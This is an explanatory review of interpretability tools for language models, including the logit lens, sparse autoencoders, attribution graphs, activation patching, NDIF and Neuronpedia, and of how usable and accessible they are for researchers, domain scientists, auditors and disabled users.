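# Human-centred interpretability tools: what makes displays of learned model representations usable beyond specialists

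## What interpretability tools show and who uses them

Interpretability tools are programs that display what a neural network has learned in a form that a person can inspect. They are needed because engineers design the training procedure and supply the data, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, and those numbers have no labels or comments. A tool takes some of these numbers, or some of the values they produce on a particular input, and turns them into a list, a grid, a diagram or a sentence.

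*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of inspection back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks could learn units with a meaning people could recognise. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman plotted how the inner state of a small network changed as it processed a sentence word by word. Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of an image network detected edges and the deeper layers detected more complex patterns. Over the next two years, researchers examined the neurons of text networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Specialists did this work, largely for other specialists. The branch that studies a network's internal computations, rather than only its inputs and outputs, is now called mechanistic interpretability, and most current tools for language models come from it.

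### How a language model produces text

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model splits text in its own way. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, their paper on a browser tool of that name. A model then looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

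Every layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another, and only from earlier positions to later ones. A multilayer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position by itself. Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there:

state after this layer = state after the previous layer + attention output + perceptron output

An activation is the vector at one layer and one position, and the residual stream is the series of activations at one position across all layers. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, researchers can split a late activation into the contributions of the components that added to it. This is one of the main reasons they can analyse such models at all.

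After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. A further step turns the scores into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token. The software then appends that token to the text and runs the model again. People who know language models only as chatbots may be surprised that the model computes a prediction at every position of the input, not only at the end, and that a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs.

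### What the tools display

Some displays take a single unit, a neuron or channel, and list the inputs that activate it most. If all ten snippets in a list contain the word "blue", the viewer concludes that the neuron stands for blue. Barez and colleagues accept that conclusion only if the neuron also stays close to zero when the input contains nothing blue, and if changing its value pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. A list of the strongest examples doesn't show whether either condition holds. Worse, many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that have no connection a human can see.

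For this reason much of the field has moved from neurons to features, meaning directions in the space of activations that are supposed to stand for one concept each. Several can be present in one activation. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the token "dog" as an example, from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" all at once. The usual instrument for separating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a great many activations from one place in the model. It rewrites an activation *h* as *Dz*, where *D* is a dictionary of directions, several times as many as *h* has numbers, and *z* lists how strongly each direction is present. In the standard version, training minimises

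‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The left-hand term measures how much the copy differs from the original. The right-hand term penalises large values in *z*, so nearly all of them end up at zero. The setting *λ* controls the strength of this penalty. A higher *λ* leaves fewer features active on each token and makes the copy less exact.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a set of numbered directions, called features, without names. People, or more often now language models, name them by reading the texts on which a feature is most active and guessing what those texts have in common. A feature dashboard shows these texts on one page with a histogram of the feature's activation and the output tokens it makes more likely. Neuronpedia, an open platform, gives access to published features for several models. The labels are hypotheses, and the features themselves can also be flawed. In a poorly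 tuned SAE, between 10 and 50 per cent of the features may almost never activate. Some features duplicate each other. A general feature may also fail to activate because a more specific one has absorbed its direction, so an inactive feature is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

An attribution graph shows how a model's features influence one another on a single prompt. Each node is an active feature, each edge is the direct influence of one feature on another, and the paths lead to the output token. To compute the edges, researchers train additional features to imitate the model's perceptrons, hold the attention patterns fixed and trace the influence through what remains. The graph is therefore only as accurate as the imitation, and it does not explain why the model attended where it did. The full graph has far more nodes and edges than anyone can follow, so somebody must prune and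 group them, and viewers see this edited version. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, the general term for a set of connected components that carries out some behaviour, typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in that behaviour.

Two-dimensional maps of activations go back at least to Elman's plots of 1991. An activation in a large model is a vector of thousands of numbers, so a two-dimensional map discards most of the information. Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors differ most and plots each vector by its position along them. Points far apart on such a map do differ, but points close together may also differ greatly along directions the plot leaves out, so a tidy cluster is a suggestion to follow up with another method.

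The logit lens displays activations as words instead of points. Normally the model applies its unembedding matrix once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier activation and lists the tokens with the highest scores, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Tools usually lay the results out as a grid, with layers along one side and input positions along the other. Cells from early layers often hold odd or unrelated words, while those from later layers converge on the answer. The method is limited because a middle layer need not store its information in the format that the last layer uses. Newer lenses try to account for this. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens estimates an activation's average effect on the model's later output, but it too gives clear results only over part of the depth, roughly from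 38 to 92 per cent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

All the displays described so far show a model running without intervention. In activation patching, a researcher intervenes by copying an activation from one run into another, then checks whether the output changes.

### The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum

Lincroft and colleagues illustrate the logit lens and patching together in an example that uses Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and two prompts that differ only in the landmark. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome".

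At layer 20, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the token "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt. Attention runs only from earlier positions to later ones, so the words "is in the city of" cannot affect this activation. The activation therefore contains information about the tower's location even though the request for it comes later in the prompt.

The readout cannot establish that the model answers "Paris" because of what it holds at this point. A token may rank high in a middle layer without affecting anything later, and information that the model does rely on may never appear near the top of the list. In the same paper's other prompt, "Rome" is among the ten highest-ranked tokens at layer 40 over "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", but the token that the model actually predicts to follow "um" is not. "Rome" may matter several words later or not at all, and the readout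 alone does not show which.

Patching can decide the matter, at least for one spot. It takes a third run:

1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the activation at layer 20 over "Tower".
2. Run the Colosseum prompt and note that it ends in "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 put the saved activation in place of the one over "um", and let the model compute everything after that as usual.

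The model now completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Paris". If it had still produced "Rome", the information that separates the two prompts would have been somewhere else, but the readout showing "France" and "Paris" would have looked the same.

The logit lens, dashboards and maps provide evidence about what a model represents, meaning the information that a method can extract from its activations. To find out whether the model also uses that information, someone has to change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly.

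Even so, one successful patch shows only that the copied activation was enough to change the answer at this layer, at this position and for this pair of prompts. Lincroft and colleagues point out that the information may also sit in other places and that another pair of landmarks may behave differently. They also write that the patch shows that the output depends on the tokens the user had read in the cell, which seems to go slightly too far. The patch moved the entire vector, including anything the lens did not list, so it does not show that "Paris" or "France" was the part that changed the answer.

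Researchers therefore repeat the procedure over many layers, positions and prompt pairs, and put a number on each result. If *M* is the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome", a common score is

recovery = (*M* in the patched run − *M* in the Colosseum run) / (*M* in the Eiffel Tower run − *M* in the Colosseum run)

A value near 1 means the patch closed nearly all of the gap between the two prompts, and a value near 0 means it had almost no effect. The score can also go above 1 or below 0, and it becomes unstable when the two original runs hardly differ.

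### Who the users are

The value of a display like this depends on its usability and accessibility for the people it is meant to serve. Usability is how accurately, quickly and easily the intended users can do their task with a tool. Accessibility is whether people can use the tool at all, given their knowledge, coding skill, computing power, language or disability. A programming library for patching may suit a researcher well but be inaccessible to anyone who does not write Python. Most visitors to a free web page may be unable to answer the question they came with, even if they can all use the page. The two problems also need different remedies. Running the model on a remote server removes the need for powerful hardware, but it does not help someone who cannot tell what a shaded cell represents.

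*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes two obstacles that mainly concern accessibility. Users need a thorough knowledge of model internals and specialised libraries, and most methods need the model's weights, which the companies behind many of the most powerful systems do not release. Without the weights, even trained researchers outside those companies cannot use most methods on these systems.

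In practice, the main users of interpretability tools have been the people who build models. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), which drew on interviews about an older generation of methods, found that engineers and data scientists were the chief users of explanations of individual predictions. They used them to check models before release rather than to explain anything to end users. Most tools are still made for trained researchers, who want to know which components produce a behaviour, whether a hypothesis about it holds up when they intervene on the model, and what to change in the model as a result. A researcher shown the Eiffel Tower patch, for example, would want to see results for the other layers and for fifty more landmarks.

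Scientists in other fields may be interested in a model only for what it can teach them about their own subject. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that if a network outperforms every human-designed tool on a problem, such as predicting protein structure, it probably represents something about the world that nobody knows yet, and that a biologist could learn it by looking inside the network. Few can do so at present, because the work requires a rare combination of skills in machine learning, interpretability and the science itself, which is needed to recognise a new pattern. Doctors who use a model have a more immediate question. Radiologists, for example, want to know whether a suggested diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs, and a map of active pixels is not enough to tell them.

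Auditors look for faults that the developer has missed or has not mentioned. According to Sharkey and colleagues, an auditor who can probe the network directly has a better chance of finding rare but costly errors that behavioural tests easily miss. But an auditor also has to show that the evidence supports the finding, and this is easy to get wrong with internal evidence. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) used a language model as the auditor and gave it SAE labels, logit lens readouts and similar material on 60 policy passages. The model cited about ten items per report, and almost as many when Yoo swapped in material from a different case. Because the auditor was a fairly small language model, the result is mainly a warning about automated audits. Whether human auditors would notice the swap is an open question.

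Policymakers will seldom open a dashboard themselves. They need summaries of whether the whole system is fair or complies with a rule, and they rely on someone else to interpret the display. Sharkey and colleagues list several ways a regulator could use such interpretations, including investigating an incident that the EU AI Act requires a developer to report, or giving citizens the explanation of an automated decision that European data protection law entitles them to. When their review appeared, frontier AI governance efforts rarely specified how understanding a model's internals would help to carry them out.

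Everyday chatbot users just need to decide whether to believe an answer. One proposal is a panel next to the conversation that shows in real time which internal features are influencing the replies and displays a warning when a safety-relevant feature activates.

These groups overlap, and a job title is an unreliable guide to what somebody needs from a tool, because the same biologist may have several different needs in one week. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) classifies people's needs instead. Of the 58 works it draws on, 16 mention a need to understand the model, 10 a wish to learn about a domain, and 5 a need to know the model's strengths and limitations, including when to be sceptical of a prediction.

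### Four positions

Opinions about what to build for these people fall into four groups. Some would open the tools to non-specialists, so that people who use models or are responsible for them can examine them directly. Others would design first for trained researchers, because they can tell a discovery from an artefact of the method and everyone else relies on their findings. A third group would replace graphs and grids with a language model's descriptions of activations, written in sentences that need no training to read. A fourth would test every display before anyone trusts it, whatever the audience, because a clear and attractive display can still be wrong.

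They disagree first about whether people read displays correctly. People have often misread older methods, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most. Lincroft and colleagues cite work in which end users took highlighted regions for causes when the model did not rely on them, and other work in which machine learning practitioners relied on such tools for more than they could support. If training does not protect against misreading, then misreading is as much an argument against designing only for researchers as it is against opening the tools to everyone. But hardly any of this evidence concerns features, lenses or patching.

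They also disagree about whether non-specialists learn anything lasting about how models work, or only how to operate an interface. A related worry is that people who have seen the inside of a model rely on it more without getting better at judging when they should. Some studies of explanations for language models found that explanations brought trust into line with the model's reliability, while others found that they inflated it.

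Researchers have proposed different criteria for successful interpretability work. Orgad and colleagues would judge it by whether it enables decisions outside the field that nobody would otherwise have made. One of the criteria Barez and colleagues propose is understanding, tested by whether people predict a model's behaviour better with an explanation than without one. They also want separate evidence that explanations are faithful, because they think the field has rewarded explanations for being persuasive. A tool can lead to a good decision while giving its user a false belief about the model, as when an auditor blocks a faulty model because of a mistaken feature label.

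## The case for opening the tools to people outside the specialism

There are too few trained researchers to look at everything the tools now display. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), the Neuronpedia platform alone held more than 50 million written explanations of features and other units in March 2025. At one minute per explanation, a person reading for 2,000 hours a year would need over 400 years to read them all.

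One reason to bring in non-specialists is that they have different questions from specialists. A hospital may want to know whether a model relies on a patient's postcode, and interpretability researchers are unlikely to look into that unless the hospital asks. This is a better reason than the shortage of people to explain learned features, which is a weak reason by itself because language models now write such explanations by the million.

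People outside the specialism may also have knowledge that specialists lack. One Neuronpedia dashboard shows a feature that raises the scores of "neurons", "hippocampus", "cortical" and "dopamine". The feature has two labels, "references to neurons in brain-related contexts" and "references to neurons and their characteristics". A neuroscientist might think to test whether it also responds to text about the brain's other cells, a worm's nervous system or artificial neural networks. A machine learning researcher could run the same tests but might not think of them.

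Sharkey and colleagues make this case briefly in their review's discussion of human-computer interaction with model internals. They expect that people who can understand a network's internals will be able to control it according to their own preferences. They suggest combining a chatbot's text box with controls that act directly on the model. A user who wants a less formal reply could then adjust a setting instead of describing the change in words. In an early version, called steering, the user picks a feature and a strength, and the software adds that feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text.

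The review does not specify what an auditor's display must contain or how to test it. So far, people who hold this position have mostly worked on removing practical barriers.

### Code

Most methods began as Python code, and NNsight, an open-source library, makes that code shorter. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the library on Llama-3.1-8B with the prompt "The truth is the". The program sets three neurons in one layer to a high value at the last token, and the model then gives the opposite of its usual answer, for example "lie" instead of "truth". This intervention takes three lines in NNsight, compared with six in PyTorch, the programming library on which NNsight builds. The shorter code is convenient for programmers, but writing it still requires knowing how to program.

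Web interfaces let people use interpretability tools without writing any code. In October 2025 NDIF, the project behind NNsight, opened a public beta of Workbench, a site where people can explore a 405-billion-parameter model from a browser. Neuronpedia, PatchLens and Transformer Explainer also run in a browser, as does ELIA, which adds written explanations to its displays.

A web page offers only the experiments its designers foresaw, but coding agents may remove this limit. By April 2026, building an interpretability tool or starting a research project often took a few dollars and a good prompt, according to Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. One project they present, MechInterp-Replication, works on a MacBook and supplies an instruction to paste into a coding agent, which then tries to repeat a published study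 on a small model and submits the results for review. A biologist could have an agent write exactly the experiment she has in mind, but she would not be able to check the code.

### Computing power

Large models do not fit on ordinary computers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimate that running a model of 530 billion parameters takes one terabyte of memory, which would fill thirteen graphics processors of 80 gigabytes each. Even specialists have trouble at this scale. The same group examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. More capable open models were available, and the group suspects that engineering and infrastructure problems kept researchers from using them. This is plausible, though some surely chose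 small models because they are easier to understand.

Their remedy is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded on shared machines and runs other people's experiments on them. An experiment goes through four steps:

1. The user writes the experiment with NNsight, which records the operations without running them.
2. NNsight turns the record into an intervention graph, a description of what to compute, where in the model to read values and where to write new ones.
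3. The user's computer sends this graph to the server, which runs the model and carries out each operation when the computation reaches the right place.
4. The server returns only the values that the user asked to save.

Formally, the model is a graph *C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*), in which *V* contains the values, *A* the operations and *E* the links between them. The experiment is a second graph, *C′* = (*V′*, *A′*, *E′*), and two sets of links join it to the model:

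getters ⊆ *V* × *A′*  and  setters ⊆ *V′* × *A*

A getter passes a value from the model to the experiment, and a setter passes a value back. To patch the Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum prompt, a user needs a getter at layer 20 over "Tower" and a setter at layer 20 over "um". The combined graph cannot contain a loop. Because layer 30 depends on layer 10, an experiment cannot read a value at layer 30 and use it to change layer 10 in the same run.

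NDIF saves money because many users share one copy of the model, whereas each group on a conventional research cluster has to load and run its own. Petals, an earlier system, spreads a model over many people's machines, but it has to send the model's internal states between machines and back to any user who wants to change them. NDIF instead sends the experiment to the model, and the experiment is usually much smaller than the internal states.

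According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the NNsight software is available worldwide, but free computing time on NDIF, which the US National Science Foundation pays for, goes only to educational and research users with an American affiliation or collaborator. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart built, like NDIF, because most tools require researchers to host the models themselves. Neither service can give researchers access to the internals of a model whose owner keeps the weights secret.

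The other remedy is to do the computing once and publish the results. To build a feature dashboard, somebody has to run a large body of text through the model and store where each feature was active, but anyone can then view the dashboard without running the model. Publishing results can also give the public a limited view of a closed model. For example, Neuronpedia displays the attribution graphs that Anthropic published for Claude Haiku 3.5, though visitors cannot request graphs for their own prompts.

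Someone must still pay to produce stored results, and training a large SAE is expensive. *ICA Lens*, a toolkit that Neuronpedia added in November 2026, tries to find features without that training. It builds on the observation that meaningful directions are selective. A direction that represents legal language, for example, would have values near zero on most text and large values on a little of it, whereas values along a random direction tend to form a bell curve. The toolkit therefore searches for directions whose values depart from a bell curve. Its makers present it as a first look before paying for a large SAE.

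### Setup, and the history of Neuronpedia

A newcomer can spend longer installing a library, downloading a model and getting the two to work together than running the experiment. Neuronpedia's tools are free and, according to its *Introduction*, require "no setup and no GPU". Neuronpedia has also run the longest trial so far of involving the public, with mixed results.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. He soon turned it into a game for people with no technical knowledge, with pixel-art characters, a leaderboard and a shop. Players saw one neuron at a time, with the texts that activated it most, and either voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one, which a language model then scored. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and by Lin's account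 half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

That result is only limited evidence that ordinary people can interpret neurons. Players could vote for an existing explanation they liked, so they presumably wrote their own mostly where they saw room for improvement. The automatic score also often ignored context, so if a neuron responded to "cat" only after a colour, "the word cat" could score higher than a more exact explanation. Lin found his first players on AI safety forums, where some readers were interpretability researchers, and the published figures do not separate the researchers' explanations from everyone else's.

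Lin closed the game in early 2024 because he had concluded that it served only one part of one research question. He rebuilt the site for researchers under the direction of Joseph Bloom, who worked on SAEs. In March of that year the site added an interface that let other programs use its data and functions. A year later Lin published the code, mainly because his small team had become a bottleneck, since every new method needed their engineering time. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own model and data, or add a tool to the public site.

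Lin announced the open-source release as interpretability tools for "absolutely everyone". The current introduction describes a narrower purpose, to speed up researchers' work by handling visualisation, hosting and sharing for them. So the best-known attempt to involve the public ended with its founder deciding that he could do more good by serving specialists. People who favour openness can rightly reply that he never closed the site to the public and that it is far more capable than it was as a game, but neither point shows that non-specialists are using it.

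The next large step was circuit-tracer, a library for making attribution graphs. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote it, and the company released it in May 2025 so that "anyone can build on our research" (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Until then, few people outside Anthropic could make such a graph. Now visitors to Neuronpedia could type a sentence and get one within seconds for Google's Gemma-2-2B model. Two weeks later, users had made almost 5,000 graphs, as Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, and the site had recently handled a record 100,000 automated requests in a day.

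Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) have since extended the library to any model in Transformers, a widely used collection of open models, provided that someone first writes a short file matching the model's parts to the library's names (*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). The original graphs held attention fixed, but in April 2026 Neuronpedia added graphs that include it, using a method from the OpenMOSS group at Fudan University. So far the new graphs work on Qwen3-1.7B, which is far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots.

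Neuronpedia now lists more than 40 models, up from 11 in March 2025, and holds over five terabytes of data. Its front page advertises a search over 50 million features, but that figure seems out of date, since Chanin and colleagues announced more than 64 million for Google's Gemma 3 models alone. Visitors can also browse over 36,000 attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. The latest post listed on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, is dated 9 November 2026 and announces 8.6 million neurons with 1.3 million "community explanations". This is 130 times what the game collected, but the introduction credits the explanations to community researchers, so they don't show that the public has come back.

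### Scientists from other fields

The argument that domain experts recognise what machine learning researchers miss is easiest to test with models trained on scientific data. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and two public sites, InterPLM and InterProt, let biologists browse the models' features. Visitors can see which proteins a feature is most active on and which part of each protein it responds to.

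InterPLM checked its features against a database in which biologists had marked binding sites, structural motifs and other known properties. If a feature is active at the marked positions and inactive elsewhere, it probably tracks that property. The check works only for known properties, so a feature with no match may be a discovery or an artefact, and telling the two apart takes a biologist and often an experiment. The case for openness also requires that a biologist browsing the site would draw the right conclusion from an unfamiliar feature, and a good match does not show this.

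Sharkey and colleagues list several projects in which people learned something new from a model. In one, researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, and taught them to top grandmasters. In another, researchers examined an image network and found previously unknown visual features that help predict which proteins an immune cell produces. The chess project shows that a domain expert can learn a concept that a machine found first, but the grandmasters did not extract the concepts themselves.

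Scientists from other fields may bring methods that are as useful as their concepts. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, built a tool that applies motif analysis to attribution graphs. Systems biologists use this technique to look for small wiring patterns that recur in networks, such as networks of genes. His tool accepts any graph in Neuronpedia's format, so he did not have to build a graph generator first. Lin and colleagues welcome this kind of borrowing and think automated research agents are unlikely to come up with it. But because Kenney already works in machine learning, his example is little evidence of what biologists or doctors who have never trained a model could contribute.

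Neuroscientists may find it easier than most outsiders to start using these tools. *NDIF* (2026), which presents NNsight to neuroscientists, compares the tool's interventions to lesion studies, in which researchers observe what an animal or patient can no longer do after damage to part of the brain, and to optogenetics, in which they switch cells on or off with light. People trained in these methods already know that damage to one part of the brain can disrupt an ability that is produced elsewhere. The same caution applies to activation patching, and many newcomers from machine learning have yet to learn it.

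### Disabled users

Even when a tool is free, hosted and code-free, some people may be unable to use it. Most of the displays are highly visual. Logit lens grids rely on shading, a dashboard marks active words by the strength of a colour, and an attribution graph may have dozens of nodes with crossing lines. Someone with a colour-vision deficiency may be unable to tell two shades apart. A blind user needs a screen reader, which reads a page aloud but can convey little of a drawing that has no accompanying text.

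The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual standard for websites, require that sites never convey information by colour alone and that people can operate every function from a keyboard. Interpretability tools partly meet these requirements. Neuronpedia's newer graphs draw attention nodes as triangles and other features as circles, which helps people who cannot rely on colour. Neuronpedia's *Interpretability Explorer*, a graph of tools and papers, has keyboard instructions for selecting a node (enter or space), moving it (arrow keys) and removing it (delete).

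Those commands let a user rearrange the picture, but a blind user cannot use them to find out what a node connects to. The Explorer also has contributors hover over a node to add something, which is hard for anyone who cannot control a mouse precisely. It does not yet work well on a phone, which is the only computer some people have.

Better versions would not be hard to make. A grid can print the probability in each cell as well as shading it. A graph can also be shown as a list of features, each with its strongest inputs and outputs, in order and with numbers. Neuronpedia stores its graphs as structured text and its code is open, so an outside developer could add such a list. The list would probably help sighted newcomers too, since a dense graph is hard for anyone to follow.

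How well disabled people can use the current tools is much less clear. Neither Neuronpedia's introduction nor Lin's posts on the open-source release and on circuit-tracer mention any tests with them. Until developers run such tests, they can claim that the tools are open to everyone in terms of cost and code, but not that disabled people can use them.

### Access and comprehension

The main objection to this position is that people can open these tools without understanding what they show. On the dashboard for the brain-cell feature, the list of words the feature makes more likely is easy to read. Next to it is a list of words the feature makes less likely, which includes "Vend", "weather", "Carnival" and "Destruction". A newcomer may look for the opposite of a neuron in that list, but the effects are small, and the words have no common theme and probably mean nothing. The page also gives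 an activation density of 0.033 per cent. A visitor has to work out that this is about one token in 3,000 and know that such rarity is normal for an SAE feature.

Labels can also mislead. Lin describes a feature that the older labelling method called "citation numbers", even when it used a strong language model. The feature was in fact active just before the number 8, and a newer method labelled it "say 8". The new label is more accurate, but it helps only readers who know that "say" means the feature makes that token more likely to come next.

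Releasing tools quickly makes it more likely that non-specialists will rely on displays that have not been fully checked. Neuronpedia aims to put new methods online as soon as a research group releases them. When it published a viewer for an experimental OpenAI model in April 2026, it warned that the work had not yet been fully validated and that people should be careful about using it for research. A trained researcher who reads such a warning knows which checks are missing, but a student or journalist probably does not and may well quote the display anyway.

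Friendly explanations also carry a risk, because visitors who remember only the example may mistake a theory for a measurement. Neuronpedia introduces the Jacobian lens by comparing a person who pictures a spider and counts its legs with a language model that answers the same question without writing out any steps. It then shows "spiders" at the top of the lens readout, and the site's introduction describes such readouts as concepts that the model "holds in mind". The comparison explains a difficult method vividly, but the lens only estimates effects on later output. The idea that a model has anything like a mind's workspace is a theory its proponents argue for.

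People who favour openness can answer part of this objection. Better teaching alone can close some gaps, and teaching material is starting to appear. For example, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) published a web page that starts with what a layer is and works up to training and steering with SAEs. Supporters can also point out that trained practitioners have misread displays, and that people rarely learn to read a tool's displays if they have never been allowed to use it.

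The best argument for opening the tools is that users can test what they think they see, which they can't do with a printed figure. Neuronpedia's dashboards let visitors enter their own text and see whether a feature responds. Someone who believes that the brain-cell feature is only about brains can type a sentence about artificial neurons and find out within seconds. But this helps only visitors who already have a doubt, and a plausible label tends to remove doubts.

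The 5,000 graphs and 100,000 daily requests show that people want access, but these figures can't settle the case for opening the tools to non-specialists, because the requests come from programs and the graphs may have come largely from researchers. A more informative test would be to show newcomers a feature's dashboard, ask them to predict which of twenty new sentences will activate the feature, and then check their answers by entering the sentences in the text box.

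## The case for designing first for trained researchers

Trained researchers make most of the discoveries in interpretability, so supporters of this position want tools designed for them first. Researchers need speed, exact values and a lot of information on one screen, and a designer who simplifies the screen for newcomers can easily remove something important. For example, the activation density on a Neuronpedia dashboard lets a researcher see at a glance whether a feature is in use and whether it responds to everything.

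The argument from speed is older than SAEs. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020), which introduced a browser tool for examining language models, estimated that switching tools or adapting research code could take up to several days of work. A researcher who spends that long on every hypothesis will test only a few.

### The interface as part of the method

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) treated the interface as part of the research. They wrote that machine learning researchers had developed powerful methods but neglected the interfaces, while specialists in human-computer interaction had built interfaces without engaging deeply with the methods. Their own designs assume a user who knows what a layer and a channel are, although they did not argue that researchers should come first.

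Their main example is GoogLeNet, an image classifier, looking at a picture of a Labrador retriever. The activations at one layer form a cube. Two of its sides correspond to positions in the picture and the third to the channels, each of which detects something. Olah and colleagues replaced the channel numbers with images that they had optimised to activate each channel, so that a researcher sees a floppy ear or a dog's snout instead of an index. They then estimated how much each channel contributed to the answer:

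attribution = activation × rate at which the output rises with that activation

When the user hovers over a channel, the interface shows where in the picture it is active. Clicking the channel shows which channels in earlier layers contributed to it. The researcher can then investigate whether the floppy ear counted towards "Labrador retriever", which a heatmap of important pixels does not show.

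"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" uses pictures rather than words to represent what neurons detect because words lose information. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them, and the label "floppy ear" would hide these differences. Some patterns, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, are familiar but have no good name. A network may also learn abstractions that no human has, and a researcher hoping to discover one especially needs a display that isn't limited to known concepts.

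But no one can take in the whole cube, which holds tens of thousands of values. Adding them up by position or by channel makes the display manageable but hides some of the information. Olah and colleagues used matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few groups. The designer can factorise the activations to show what the network detected, the gradients to show what would change its behaviour, or the attributions to show what caused the present answer. Deciding what to leave out of a display therefore also determines which question readers can use it to answer, and this is a good reason to involve researchers in the design.

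The groups fit only one image, so the software must compute new ones for each image. Some neurons respond to both cats and cars, and a single visualization of such a neuron may show only one. Olah and colleagues also called their interfaces speculative.

### More features than anyone can read

Researchers who moved from neurons to features got cleaner units but many more of them. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) write in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that, as far as they know, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic created the first visual tool for ranking and exploring SAE features in 2023. Callum McDougall's SAE Visualizer and the SAEDashboard library made similar feature dashboards available as open-source code.

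A dashboard suits close work on one feature, and the parts a beginner might skip are often the useful ones. Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature from a news classifier whose strongest examples all concern nuclear weapons. At lower activations, it responds to international conflict in general, including troops, threats and autonomous states. Another feature's strongest examples concern the Space Shuttle, but at lower activations it responds to the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. A simplified page with only the top five examples would make both features look more specific than they are.

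Dashboards do not help a researcher decide which feature to open. Even a small SAE for a news classifier may have 6,144 features, and a set covering all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 features per layer, has about 426,000. Designers have responded by following an old rule of information visualisation, to give an overview first and details on demand. They provide search, rankings and maps that lead to a dashboard, and some way to check conclusions drawn from the dashboard. Three recent systems apply the rule quite differently.

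### Starting from a concept

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for researchers who want to know where a model represents a particular concept. Its six linked panels guide them through identification, interpretation and validation.

1. The researcher types a concept, and GPT-4o suggests a more precise wording. An embedding model turns the query and the label of every feature into vectors, and the software measures how closely they match.
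2. The software recommends a layer. It takes the 10, the 100 and the 1,000 best-matching features in the whole model, ranks the SAEs each time by how many of these features they contain, and averages the three ranks. With invented numbers, an SAE that comes first, third and second gets an average rank of 2.
3. The researcher looks at a map of that SAE's features, with a red pin at the query. Zooming in splits 10 broad clusters into 30 and then 90, each with a few keywords.
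4. A click on a feature opens its details, including a plot that ranks sample texts in two ways, by how strongly they activate the feature and by how well they match its label. If the label is good, the texts lie along a diagonal.
5. The researcher types new text to see whether the feature responds, and then uses the feature to steer the model.

In one of two worked cases, an expert searched for "plant", chose layer 4 and found feature 983, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". One sample text, which used "plant" to mean a factory, lay far from the diagonal because it activated the feature strongly but matched the label poorly. So the feature responds mainly to the word "plant", whatever it means. Steering still showed a link with botany. When the expert raised the feature, the model continued a sentence about a beautiful garden with more plants. When the expert suppressed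 it, the text moved on to the surroundings and to feelings. Someone who relied on only the label or only steering would have missed the factory sense.

The other case is less convincing. An expert compared two superhero features and found that feature 9638 responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The expert concluded that 9638 is specific to entertainment franchises and that the other feature, 6610, captures heroes in general. The test supports the first conclusion, but the second would require 6610 to respond to Hercules, and Li and colleagues describe it responding only to the names of modern superheroes.

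Li and colleagues recruited 12 computer science students who had taken part in research on language models for their user study. Each had 20 minutes of training, 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and 20 minutes to explore a topic of their own, followed by a questionnaire and an interview. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 out of 5 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use the system again. One participant said that relevant and irrelevant features were sometimes too close together on the map. Another pointed out that users need to know what different layers tend to represent before they can use the layer recommendations.

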